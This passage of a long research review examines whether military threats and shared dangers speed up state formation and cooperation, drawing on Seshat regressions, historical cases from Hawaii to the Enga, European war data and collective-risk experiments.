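| Centuries after iron and cavalry arrive | Scale | Approximate population | Share of the climb completed |
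|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.56 | 36,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4.88 | 76,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 5.14 | 140,000 | 41% |
| 3 | 5.35 | 230,000 | 55% |
| 4 | 5.52 | 330,000 | 67% |
| 5 | 5.64 | 440,000 | 75% |
| 10 | 5.93 | 850,000 | 95% |

On the logarithmic scale, the society has covered just over half the distance after three centuries and two thirds after four, which agrees with the lag between cavalry and the great empires. Counted in people, it has covered only a fifth of the distance after three centuries. Farming has much less effect. Without iron or cavalry, doubling the yield to 2 tonnes would raise the plateau only to 5.10, or about 125,000 people, and another thousand years of farming would raise it to 4.68.

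The plateaus are very approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. The 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, and across that range the upper plateau varies from about 90,000 people to 12 million. The pace varies less, with between 46 and 63 per cent of the climb completed in three centuries.

### What a one-century step can hide

The equation uses Seshat's one-century time step, so it can't show a response faster than a century. Averaging across regions also hides how fast each one changed. Suppose every region made the whole jump from 4.56 to 6.00 within a single generation, but in each century only a quarter of the regions that had not yet jumped did so. The average would cover 58 per cent of the distance after three centuries and 68 per cent after four, almost the same as in the table. So a slow climb in every region and sudden jumps at scattered dates would produce nearly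 the same equation. Turchin and colleagues report that the errors in their equations aren't normally distributed. Scattered jumps would have that effect, but so would other things.

One of the cases they discuss suggests that states can grow in jumps. In Hawaii, one ruler united the whole archipelago very soon after Western weapons arrived. The lag of three or four centuries is therefore best read as the time very large empires took to form across a whole region, not as a limit on how quickly one society could respond.

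Turchin accepts in his book that the approach misses shorter-term causes that still affect the outcome. Scheidel thinks historians could fill this gap because they are trained to trace such causes, but he finds that historians and Turchin's circle hardly read each other. Of the 20 most recent works citing Turchin's first book on the subject, from 2003, only one was about history in the ordinary sense, a paper on Byzantium. Scheidel blames historians for their indifference and Turchin's circle for making little effort to reach them.

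### Prediction and cause

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the economist Clive Granger developed a standard way of looking for causes in time series, which is to use earlier values to predict later ones. This rules out some mistakes, since empires in 400 BCE can't have caused cavalry in 500 BCE, but a third factor could still have caused both. If trade routes brought horses to a region first and wealth a century later, cavalry would predict the growth of states even if wealth, rather than cavalry, caused that growth.

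Turchin and colleagues collected variables for all the main theories to make it less likely that they had missed a cause. They also included terms for the influence of nearby regions and of regions with related languages, which should capture some of what spreads along trade routes. To test the equations on data not used to fit them, they set aside one of the ten parts of the world, fitted the equations to the other nine, and predicted the missing part, repeating this for each part. The predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation.

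That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a society usually resembles itself a century earlier and a forecast of no change would also do well. Without the terms for a society's own past, the equations explain 58 to 71 per cent of the variation in the data used to fit them. This is still a lot for so few variables, but some of it must come from technology and states both growing over the millennia.

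Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, simulated the spread of military technology across a map of Africa and Eurasia, where competing societies developed institutions that held them together but took resources to maintain. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states appeared between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Without the spread of military technology, it explained only 16 per cent. The regression shows mainly that events happened in the right order, and the simulation adds a specific mechanism by which war could have produced the pattern.

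The 2022 study describes its method as insufficient for absolute claims about cause, and its results as tentative until more data arrive. The researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub, was bolder in public. In its article *The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution*, Turchin says the ultimate goal is to put failed theories "to bed, once and for all". The more cautious version is right, since public works and trade may well have helped to keep large states together, as the study suggests, even if they didn't make them grow.

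### Missing data and the moralising gods

The best-known failure of research based on Seshat is the retracted 2019 *Nature* paper on moralising gods, co-written by several of the people who built the databank. The paper coded gaps in the data as absence, which is likely to push such a result in one direction. A society without writing leaves few traces of what its people believed, so belief will seem to begin when written records do, by which time the society is usually large. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos note that filling the gaps with a standard statistical method reversed the result, as did leaving them out.

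Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, used the databank again to test competing explanations for these religions. The 2022 study of social complexity also handled gaps more carefully. For each missing value, except in the measures of complexity themselves, Turchin and colleagues predicted a plausible figure from the society's other characteristics and added random error, so that the estimate would not look more certain than it was. Where experts disagreed, they picked one of the experts' answers at random. They repeated this process to produce 20 complete datasets, redrew the sample of regions at random 500 times for each dataset, and checked whether the results held across all 10,000 versions.

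There was one exception, which resembles the earlier mistake. For each of the 46 variables on military technology, a society scored 1 if there was evidence that it used the item and 0 if there wasn't. Turchin and colleagues defend this by saying that they wanted to know which weapons a society used, not which ones it knew about, and that they expect errors in single items to cancel out across so many. But the gaps in the evidence probably aren't random. Small societies tend to leave thinner records, so they would score low on both weapons and complexity for the same reason. The result for iron and cavalry is safer, because those scores come from separate maps of how the two technologies spread.

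The same problem could distort the lags. A lag runs from the first known use of a technology to the first known large state, and a few early riders are much easier to miss than a large state. If cavalry reached a region a century before the earliest surviving evidence of it, the true lag was a century longer than the measured one. Databases other than Seshat are biased too. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) finds systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding in those compiled from ethnographies.

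### Larger states and cooperation

A large population under one ruler does not necessarily cooperate. Turchin argues in his book that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality, but also institutions and beliefs that allowed ever larger groups to cooperate. He has strong evidence that size and institutions go together. According to Scheidel, the book shows that a single dimension captures 79 per cent of the variation in complexity among 536 polities. Knowing a polity's population therefore lets you make a good guess at whether it had officials, courts and writing.

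Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) quantify this relationship in *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*. As farming becomes more intensive, people live closer together and deal with more people than they can know personally, so they have to rely on rules instead of acquaintance. The model predicts that a polity's territory grows with its population to the power 5/6, and its social complexity with population to the power 1/6. Data on hundreds of polities support both predictions. If population grows tenfold, territory should become 6.8 times as large, while density and complexity each increase by 47 per cent. The society in the worked example, which grew from 36,000 to a million people, would end up with about 1.7 times its original complexity.

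Institutions therefore increased far less than population from smaller to larger polities. This comparison of polities of different sizes can't show whether the institutions came before or after the growth, or how long people took to build them. In the 2022 regression, population didn't help to predict later gains in hierarchy or government. The two findings are compatible if war and farming made polities grow and institutions determined which of them held together.

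Feinman and Nikolay Kradin, who both co-authored the 2022 study, have since expressed doubts about how well the data describe institutions. In *Battling Conceptual Inertia* (2026), Feinman praises the book as a milestone but warns that Seshat's measures of government and inequality may hide large differences in how societies shared power. An empire whose ruler took what he wanted can get the same score as one whose subjects bargained over taxes. In *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* (2026), Kradin compares Turchin's conclusions with other databases and argues that states formed in more varied ways than a single global model suggests.

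The economist Oded Galor (2026) argues in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation* that conflict led to large-scale cooperation only where people already had some of the habits that cooperation requires, and that these habits formed unevenly over the long history of foraging and farming. Elsewhere, he says, conflict deepened divisions and made politics more fragile. His account would explain why the age of farming, and not only its yield, matters in the regression, and Turchin and colleagues themselves suggest that norms and institutions take many generations to accumulate. If he is right, the three or four centuries after cavalry were the last stage of a much longer process, and a society that had not gone through the earlier stages might not have had the same result.

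## When has a military threat built institutions within a lifetime?

Great empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry, but a single society can respond to a military threat much faster. In four well-known cases from the last 250 years, rulers facing new weapons or a stronger enemy rebuilt their societies in less than 35 years.

| Society | Shock | Founding | Reaches the whole population | Founding time | Spread time |
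|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1778, first European ships | 1795, Kamehameha holds every large island but Kauai | 1810, Kauai submits | 17 years | 15 years |
| Zulu kingdom | No clear date; wars between larger neighbours by the 1810s | About 1816, Shaka takes power | Mid-1820s, defeat of the last major rival | Unknown | About 10 years |
| Prussia | 1806, defeat by Napoleon | 1807, army commission and first reform edict | 1814, permanent universal military service | 1 year | 7 years |
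| Japan | 1853, American warships near Edo | 1868, new imperial government | 1877, conscripts defeat the last samurai revolt | 15 years | 9 years |

### Conquest in Hawaii and southern Africa

Several chiefdoms were fighting over the Hawaiian islands when James Cook's ships arrived in 1778. Kamehameha, a chief on the largest island, started his wars with few guns or none. In 1790 one of his allies seized a small American schooner with its cannon, and two stranded British sailors stayed and helped Kamehameha use them. Five years later he conquered Oahu. Only Kauai joined by agreement. After a storm and an epidemic stopped two invasions of the island, its ruler accepted Kamehameha as his overlord in 1810 and went on governing it.

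Kamehameha copied Western weapons and ships but hardly any institutions. Hawaiian chiefs already had land managers who collected tribute in food and labour, and he added governors above them. He also gave his chiefs lands scattered over several islands so that, unlike French dukes, no chief had a compact territory from which to rebel. The kingdom outlived him and did not adopt a Western-style written constitution until 1840.

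Shaka built the Zulu kingdom without relying on Western weapons. In the 1810s, chiefdoms in what is now KwaZulu-Natal were fighting over cattle, pasture and trade with the coast, and the Zulu were one of the smaller groups. Chiefs already called up young men of the same age to hunt or fight together. Shaka turned these age groups into a standing army that lived in royal homesteads, and he decided when its members could marry. The army united young men who would otherwise have fought each other, but disobedience could mean death, and whole chiefdoms fled. Shaka's half-brothers killed him in 1828, yet the kingdom survived until Britain invaded in 1879.

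It is hard to judge how brutal Shaka was, because much of the evidence comes from European traders who had reasons to make him look bloodthirsty, and from testimony that a colonial official wrote down about seventy or more years later. The same upheaval also produced a state with much less coercion. Moshoeshoe, a chief in the mountains to the west, built the kingdom that became Lesotho by taking in refugees from the wars and lending them cattle.

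### Reform from above in Prussia and Japan

Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in October 1806 and took about half of the kingdom's territory the following year. By the end of 1807 the king had appointed a commission to redesign the army and issued an edict to end serfdom. Commoners could become officers from 1808. In 1813, after Napoleon's retreat from Russia, Prussia turned on him and raised about 280,000 men from a population of about 5 million.

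The Prussian reformers copied the mass army and the open officer corps from the French who had beaten them, without the revolution that had produced both. Much of the public supported the war of 1813, but conscripts had no choice about serving. Under an edict of 1811, peasants had to give up a third or half of the land they farmed to own the rest outright. The king promised a constitution in 1815 but never granted one. Schenoni argues in *Bringing War Back In* that leaders can rebuild defeated states only under a new external threat. Prussia fits this argument because French garrisons stayed in its fortresses after the peace of 1807.

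Japan took longer to found new institutions because its existing government had to fall first. In the fifteen years after American warships forced the country to open its ports, the shogun's government signed treaties that many samurai considered humiliating. The domains of Satsuma and Choshu fought Western ships in 1863 and 1864 and lost. Men from those two domains then led the coup of 1868 and the short civil war that followed, and spent the next decade dismantling the order they belonged to. They abolished some 260 domains in 1871 and introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873.

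They also borrowed more deliberately than anyone else in the table. Several of the government's most senior members toured America and Europe from 1871 to 1873 to study institutions. The navy followed British practice, the army followed first French and then German practice, and in 1878 Japan set up a general staff on the Prussian model. The government used considerable coercion, and peasants rioted against conscription. It had paid the former lords a tenth of their domains' revenue, and in 1876 it exchanged the samurai's stipends for bonds. Some samurai rebelled anyway, and the conscript army defeated them in 1877. Schools spread much more slowly than the army. Under a third of children attended in 1873, and attendance passed 90 per cent only in the early 1900s.

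### Guns among the Enga

The Enga, about half a million highland farmers in Papua New Guinea, are the closest case to a society catching up with a dangerous new technology largely on its own. Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who has studied the Enga since 1985, and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, assembled data on 501 recent wars and 129 court sessions for *Toward peace*, a 2012 paper in *Science*.

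Enga clans, which have a few hundred to a thousand members each, had long fought one another with bows and arrows under rules that limited the killing. Wiessner recalls taking her lunch up a hill in the 1980s to watch a war. A report on highland fighting from about that time, quoted by the Devpolicy Blog (2024), called it "remarkable that guns are never used". In 1990 some young men ignored their elders and brought in shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, which they got from businessmen and politicians or through the police and army. An arms race followed, and clans hired gunmen known as Rambos. When one elder tried to settle a fight in the old way, armed youths told him his day had come and gone.

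According to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), the Enga wars of 1991 to 2010 killed 4,816 people, about 1 per cent of the population. The average war killed 3.7 people before colonial rule, 19 in 1991–95, and then 17, 10 and 5 in the next three five-year periods. Wars with more than 50 deaths fell from 9 per cent of the total to 1 per cent. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so the Enga learned to stop wars early before they began to fight fewer of them. Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars* reports that the number then fell from a peak of 149 to 28 by 2010–11, though the two counts probably cover periods of different lengths.

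The village courts that helped to bring this about were older than the guns. A 1974 law let local leaders sit as magistrates in these courts and apply custom, and in 1982 a branch called Operation Mekim Save began to handle fights between clans. Wiessner's *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* describes how senior magistrates from the district hear both sides in the open air, over several sessions if necessary, until the parties agree on compensation, which has no upper limit. The killer's clan then pays, usually more than the court ordered, because generosity brings it honour.

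Collective payment gave every member of a clan a reason to restrain its own fighters, since a man who kept killing kept costing his relatives pigs and money. Rambos had been heroes while clans lived in fear, but now people called the worst of them "rubbish men" and shunned them. The fine serves the same purpose as the cow pen in Nepal, except that the relatives pay it and therefore do the policing. In about a quarter of cases, the magistrates also sent the parties home to drink Coca-Cola together and make peace, a modern version of sharing sugar cane. Some 98 per cent of cases ended in compensation or an agreement to negotiate it, though this is a generous measure of success because it includes cases where compensation had not yet been settled.

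The courts can't be the whole explanation, because they existed throughout the worst fifteen years. Wiessner also credits the war itself, which had exhausted people and driven them off their land, and the churches, which gave those who wanted to stop fighting an ideology for doing so. The national police had also withdrawn, so nobody expected an outside force to step in. Without a similar province that lacked the courts, we can't tell how much each of these mattered. It seems likely that the majority took most of the fifteen years to turn against the gunmen, and that the courts then let them act quickly.

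The Enga also had an older model to follow. *Youths, elders, and the wages of war in Enga province* (Wiessner 2010) describes heavy warfare in the early nineteenth century, followed by about a hundred years in which people kept it in check. They began paying compensation to enemies in about 1850. Measured from the arrival of guns, the founding time was zero and the spread time was fifteen to twenty years, but the principle behind the courts had taken generations to develop.

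The peace did not last. Forsyth, Kipongi and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Data Around Intergroup Violence and Sorcery Accusation–Related Violence*, counted violent incidents between groups reported in the country's two daily newspapers from 2018 to 2022. Enga had 79 of the 281 incidents, more than any other province, and reporters certainly missed many. The next war was larger. According to UCDP, the conflict data programme at Uppsala University, it began with a killing over land in November 2021, and an alliance of seven tribes then fought an alliance of nine. The two sides signed a ceasefire in September 2023. In February 2024, an ambush near Wapenamanda that involved hired gunmen killed an estimated 60 to 70 people, or 49 according to the Devpolicy Blog's *Enga tribal violence* (2024).

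A new ceasefire followed in March and formal peace accords in July 2024, but fighting broke out again in August 2025. Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025), in *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, think small breaches went unanswered because local peacemakers had no steady money even for transport and telephones. A quarrel over jobs on a road project turned violent on the province's border a month later, and a married couple died when fighters broke a police ceasefire at New Year (NBC PNG, *Two killed as tribal violence rekindles on Western Highlands-Enga border*). By August 2026 the provincial governor was backing a national gun amnesty (Dumavi 2026, *IPATAS BACKS GUN AMNESTY IN ENGA PROVINCE*), though earlier gun buybacks in Enga had failed.

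Wiessner and Pupu had warned in 2012 that conflict over mines and other resources could start a new round of war, and that as the society grew, people would become less willing to pay for kinsmen they barely knew. In *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, O'Regan (2026) found that violence in the province clustered around the Porgera gold mine, where clans dispute land and royalties. Wiessner later added that justice through compensation is hard to scale up without formal leaders and can't remove dangerous people. Both weaknesses matter more in a war between sixteen tribes. A clan can shame its own young men, but it has little influence over a gunman hired from elsewhere or a businessman in a distant city who pays for the ammunition.

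### Reforms that came too late

Qing China suffered a military shock before Japan did. Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839–42, but the central government changed very little for two decades. After a second defeat in 1860, officials built arsenals, shipyards and a foreign office, but kept the existing tax system and the classical examinations for office. After Japan beat China in 1895, the emperor attempted broad reform in 1898, but his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, stopped it after about a hundred days. The court took up many of the same measures after 1901 and abolished the examinations in 1905, more than sixty years after the first defeat and seven years before the dynasty fell in 1912.

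Some Chinese elites had responded much faster to a different threat. When the Taiping rebels overran the Yangtze valley in the early 1850s, the official Zeng Guofan and the landowners of Hunan raised a new army within about two years, and the provinces financed such forces with a new tax on goods in transit. This cooperation remained parochial. The armies were loyal to their commanders and provinces, and when Japan attacked in 1894, China's southern fleet largely stayed out of the war.

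The obstacle in Poland-Lithuania was the liberum veto, a constitutional rule that let any single deputy end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Only one session passed any laws during the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763. Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the veto and paid deputies to use it. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took territory with about a third of the country's people. The remaining state created a national education commission in 1773, voted for a much larger army in 1788, and in May 1791 adopted a constitution that abolished the veto.

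That was a founding time of 19 years from the first partition, not much longer than Japan's 15. But the reformers had acted later than their neighbours, and the new constitution shortened the time they had left by alarming Catherine II of Russia, who invaded in 1792 with the support of Polish nobles opposed to it. By 1795 Poland-Lithuania no longer existed.

### What separated the two groups

Neither existing administration nor access to foreign models explains the difference. Qing China had a larger and older civil service than Japan or Prussia, and the Zulu had hardly any officials. China and Japan could study the same foreign models. China sent 120 boys to school in the United States from 1872 but called them home in 1881, fearing that they were becoming too American. Officials who had risen through the classical examinations had little reason to want graduates of foreign schools as rivals.

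Elites in all these cases stood to lose from both the enemy and reform. The successful governments could overrule or compensate the people who would lose from reform. Prussian landlords received land, and Japanese lords received pensions. In Poland, one deputy could block all legislation, and a foreign power could bribe that deputy. The Qing court could have overruled its officials, but for decades it could survive a defeat by opening ports and paying indemnities. It was therefore under less pressure to reform than the Prussian king, whom Napoleon had left with half a kingdom. Schenoni considers repeated external threats necessary for rebuilding a defeated state, but they were not sufficient in China.

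Time also mattered. Napoleon lost an army in Russia just as Prussia was ready to fight, and no Western power tried to conquer Japan while it rebuilt. Reforms were quickest where people could extend something they already had, such as the Enga's compensation payments or the age groups of southern Africa. This fits Galor's argument that conflict produces cooperation only where some of the necessary habits already exist.

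Historians remember these societies because of their outcomes, while small chiefdoms that tried what Shaka did and failed have mostly left no record. With so few cases, almost any list of factors can be made to fit.

### Did war make Europe's states?

The evidence from early modern Europe covers states that lost as well as states that won. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, rulers who needed money for armies built the means to tax, and those who did so best conquered the others. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) tested the territorial part of this theory in *War Did Make States*. They combined maps of European borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states, and counted a territorial gain as a result of war only if the two states involved had been on opposite sides.

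They measured how concentrated Europe's territory was by squaring each state's share of the total area and adding up the squares:

concentration = Σ sᵢ²

The probability that two places chosen at random lie in the same state rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is like going from eleven states of equal size to between four and five. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, because many tiny ones survived.

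War accounts for much of this. Larger states gained more territory than smaller ones, and their advantage was much greater in wartime. Cederman and colleagues also compared every pair of states and found that past gains from war predicted further gains from war, even after controlling for fixed differences between pairs. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by fighting, while France gained slightly more territory peacefully than through war.

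The evidence on losers is weaker. Overall, large states were more likely to disappear than small ones, which contradicts the simple idea that war weeded out the weak. In wartime, however, small states disappeared more often. Earlier losses in war did little to predict later ones in the analysis of single states, but they did predict them in the comparison of pairs.

Other scholars give war a smaller role. The political scientist Scott Abramson, whose border maps Cederman and colleagues used, stresses trade and economic conditions. Others point to inheritance and marriage between dynasties. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* presents the case that the medieval Church mattered more. Cederman and colleagues consider most of these explanations complementary to their own. That is reasonable for dynasties at least, since rulers often arranged marriages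 in peace treaties.

Cederman and colleagues also acknowledge that war and growth caused each other and that no method could cleanly separate the two over three centuries. Their data cover only Europe, and they cite work suggesting that the states of East Asia formed in the first millennium mainly by learning from one another. Even in Europe the pattern ended, as concentration stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century but fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

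The study's most important limit as evidence on the speed of cooperation is that it measures land, not institutions. European states fought for three hundred years and grew larger, but until the French Revolution most of them still governed through local lords and privileged provinces. Prussia introduced universal military service within eight years of its defeat, but it relied on officials and tax records that earlier wars had helped to create, so its quick reform was partly a product of those three centuries of war.

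## Does danger make people cooperate more, and for how long?

Most surveys and experiments suggest that danger makes people slightly more cooperative, mainly towards their own group. How long the change lasts is much less certain. These studies can directly measure people's willingness to cooperate over months or even days. Historical records can date an edict or a peace treaty, but they contain little evidence of how willing ordinary people were to cooperate.

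### People who lived through war

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 19 studies of how wartime violence affects later social behaviour and reanalysed the data from the 16 that were similar enough to compare. Most of these studies took place in Burundi, Georgia, Israel, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Tajikistan or Uganda, and one covered 35 countries, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. Nearly all compared people who had suffered more violence with people who had suffered less, often in the same village.

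Some outcomes came from surveys about behavior such as voting and joining local groups. Others came from games played for real money, such as one in which a player divides a sum with an anonymous partner who has no say in the split. Bauer and colleagues converted the results to standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Effect of exposure to war, in standard deviations | Number of estimates |
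|---|---|---|
| All outcomes combined | 0.08 | 17 |
| Cooperative behaviour in games | 0.18 | 15 |
| The same, towards the player's own group | about 0.25 | 12 |
| The same, towards outsiders | 0.04 | 4 |
| Leading or taking part in community work | 0.17 | 8 |
| Membership of local groups | 0.12 | 11 |
| Interest in politics | 0.02 | 7 |
| Voting | −0.01 | 10 |
| Trust | −0.04 | 9 |

The combined effect is small. If we picked one person who had seen more violence and one who had seen less, the first would be more cooperative about 52 times in 100. For behaviour towards the player's own group, the figure would be about 57. The effects on voting, trust, political interest and behaviour towards outsiders were too small to distinguish from zero.

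The pattern is clearest in Sierra Leone, which had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. In a survey of more than 10,000 households, 44 per cent of respondents said the war had killed a member of their household. People from households that had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings. In a separate experiment eight years after the war, direct victims were 23 points less selfish towards people from their own village, but no less selfish towards people from a distant village. Young street footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and referees showed them more yellow and red cards.

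This cooperation is parochial, favouring people's own group, though Bauer and colleagues call the evidence for this preliminary. Few studies tested behaviour towards outsiders, and those that did rarely included the side that had committed the violence. Violence between neighbours can reduce trust even within a village. In Tajikistan, where such fighting was common, people who had suffered more violence trusted their fellow villagers less.

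Studies done a decade or more after a war found gains in cooperation at least as large as those found within a year or two. But the studies covered different people in different wars, so nobody has shown that a given person stays more cooperative for that long. Attackers may also have singled out prominent families, who would have been more active in village life anyway. Researchers checked for this in several ways but could not rule it out.

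Charlotte Fiedler's later review, *What Do We Know about How Armed Conflict Affects Social Cohesion?* (2023), concludes that the early optimism has not held up and that violence tends to damage trust in particular. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because Bauer and colleagues found no gain in trust either. People can do more for their village after a war without trusting others more.

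One explanation for the gains is that people under threat hold more tightly to whatever norms their group already has. Henrich, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *War increases religiosity*, studied religious life among 1,709 people in 71 villages, five to thirteen years after the wars in Uganda, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan. People who had seen more of the war were more likely to belong to a religious group, by 14 percentage points in Uganda, 12 in Sierra Leone and 41 in Tajikistan. They were no more likely to belong only to other kinds of group, such as sports teams or neighbourhood associations. The result held among both Christians and Muslims. The study isn't independent support for the 2016 review, because the review included at least two of the same three surveys.

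People in these villages mostly turned to an existing institution. If danger strengthens existing norms in general, it can also strengthen norms that have nothing to do with cooperation, or that are hostile to outsiders. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a society that condemns homosexuality, where people who had lived through war might condemn it more strongly.

Rivalry may have a similar effect without violence. Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele (2018), in *The Origins of Human Prosociality*, found higher trust among people whose firms faced more competition. Trust also rose when competition increased in their state, when they moved to a more competitive industry, and when experimenters placed them in competing groups. The economists see this as support for cultural group selection, since competition should favour firms whose staff work well together. The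 workers who changed industry give the best evidence about speed, because their trust rose within a few years rather than over generations. But this competition depended on existing laws that stop firms from attacking one another.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

Unlike researchers who study wars, experimenters can set the level of danger. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues designed a game for this purpose, called the collective-risk dilemma. They presented it to players as an attempt to prevent dangerous climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) describes the rules. Six players receive €40 each and have ten rounds to collect €120 between them. Each player gives €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they reach the target, they keep whatever they haven't given. If they miss it, they lose everything they have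 left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

If every player gives a fair share of €20, each keeps the other €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €40 only if the disaster doesn't happen, which averages €40 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster.

| Probability of losing everything | Average kept if nobody gives | Kept if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
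|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss is 10 per cent, refusing to pay is the sensible choice for the group as well as for each player, so those groups did not really fail. At 90 per cent, the groups that missed the target did much worse than they could have. Free-riding explains only part of this. If the other five players have given €100 between them, the sixth does much better by giving the last €20 than by keeping €40 with a 90 per cent chance of losing it. But players who doubt that the others will pay have good reason to hold back too, and then the group falls short. Even at 90 per cent, half of the groups failed to solve this problem in ten rounds.

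Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, extended the game to 28 days to see whether norms would form. Their 286 participants in Spain played one round a day in groups of six that changed every day. Each player received 100 points a day, and a group that gave 300 points in total was safe. The probability of loss was 90 per cent for two weeks and 60 per cent for the other two, and about half of the players faced the higher risk first.

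Every day the players also said what they expected others to give and what they thought others believed people ought to give. Szekely and colleagues called a norm strong if these expectations agreed with one another, were accurate and fell within a narrow range. Norms scored 0.80 under the higher risk and 0.72 under the lower one, on a scale where random answers would score 0.42. Groups reached the target 75 per cent of the time under the higher risk and 48 per cent under the lower, although average gifts differed by only about 4 points. A small difference in generosity can have large consequences because a group that gives slightly less than 300 misses the target, just like one that gives nothing.

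Players also reported how much they would give in hypothetical situations. They would give 34 points on average if most of their group gave less than 50 and saw nothing wrong with that. The average was 44 if most others gave at least 50, and 49 if most others gave less than 50 but thought everyone ought to give 50. In these hypothetical answers, what others approved of affected players more than what others did.

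Cooperation rose faster than it fell. When the risk went up from 60 to 90 per cent, players raised their gifts to the high-risk level on the first day. When it went down, they gave 49.3 points on the first day, compared with 46.7 among players who had faced only the lower risk, and then cut their gifts by about a third of a point a day. At that pace, the extra cooperation would have lasted about eight days.

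*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in June 2020 with 293 new participants from the same Spanish population, and the slow decline did not replicate. Players cut their gifts as soon as the risk fell, to 45 points, which was less than players who had started with the lower risk were giving. The experimenters had also expected the first months of COVID-19 to make people more cooperative in general, but average gifts were 50.4 points, against 49.6 in 2018, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Norms were slightly stronger overall. Higher stakes therefore seem to produce stronger norms within days, but it is uncertain whether the norms outlast the danger by even a week.

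### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, players know exactly how much they have to give. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed that knowledge in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and let them buy poker chips for a common pool. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

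A fair share is 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players buy their share, a player who buys nothing saves €6 but loses 75 cents in payments from the pool and €15 in the disaster. Buying is better as long as the others can be relied on to buy too, and players could reassure one another by announcing pledges before they bought. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, a single player broke a pledge. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided the disaster.

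The experimenters then told another 20 groups that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Each player also receives 5 cents from the pool for every chip bought, so someone who buys a €1 chip gets back 20 cents, while the ten players together get back €2. The group should therefore buy all 200 chips, but each player would rather leave the €1 chips to the others.

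Sixteen of these 20 groups made the disaster certain, and the other four still faced a probability of at least 80 per cent. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Groups that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss proposed 152, pledged 147 and bought 151. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore led groups to pledge more but buy about half as many chips.

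The students played only once, whereas real negotiators can meet again and punish those who break their promises. Still, the mechanism can operate even when everyone is careful and well informed. It requires only that each contribution slightly reduces a shared risk instead of deciding whether the disaster happens. Barrett and Dannenberg mention antibiotic resistance and the collapse of fish stocks as other dangers whose thresholds nobody can locate in advance, and advanced AI may be another.

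Later experiments qualify this result slightly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate less with an uncertain threshold than with a known one, but more than with none at all. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players in a similar game do better when they can share their mood and outlook, even in culturally mixed groups, though committed free-riders ignore the messages. However, groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's games with an uncertain threshold failed even though they talked before buying.

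### Norms in the first months of COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers observe norms under a real threat, because a large team happened to have surveyed people in dozens of countries between April and December 2019. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, repeated the survey between March and July 2020, for a total of 30,431 respondents in 43 countries. They wanted to test an influential theory by Michele Gelfand, a psychologist on the team.

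Gelfand distinguishes tight cultures, which have many strong norms and punish people who break them, from loose ones, which tolerate more. In a 2011 study of 33 countries, she and her colleagues found that societies with a history of war, disease and natural disasters tended to be tighter. Their theory is that strict norms help people act together when their survival depends on it, while safer societies can allow more freedom. Andrighetto and colleagues therefore predicted that norms in general would tighten as COVID-19 spread.

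Only norms on hand washing became stronger. Respondents said in which of six situations, such as before eating or after shaking hands, people should wash their hands. The average rose from 4.07 to 4.50 situations, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries with usable answers. Fear of the virus was associated with larger increases, but the strictness of government measures was not. Norms against stealing shared resources or listening to music at a funeral did not change consistently. The overall score for tightness fell slightly, and people reported punishing rule-breakers a little less often.

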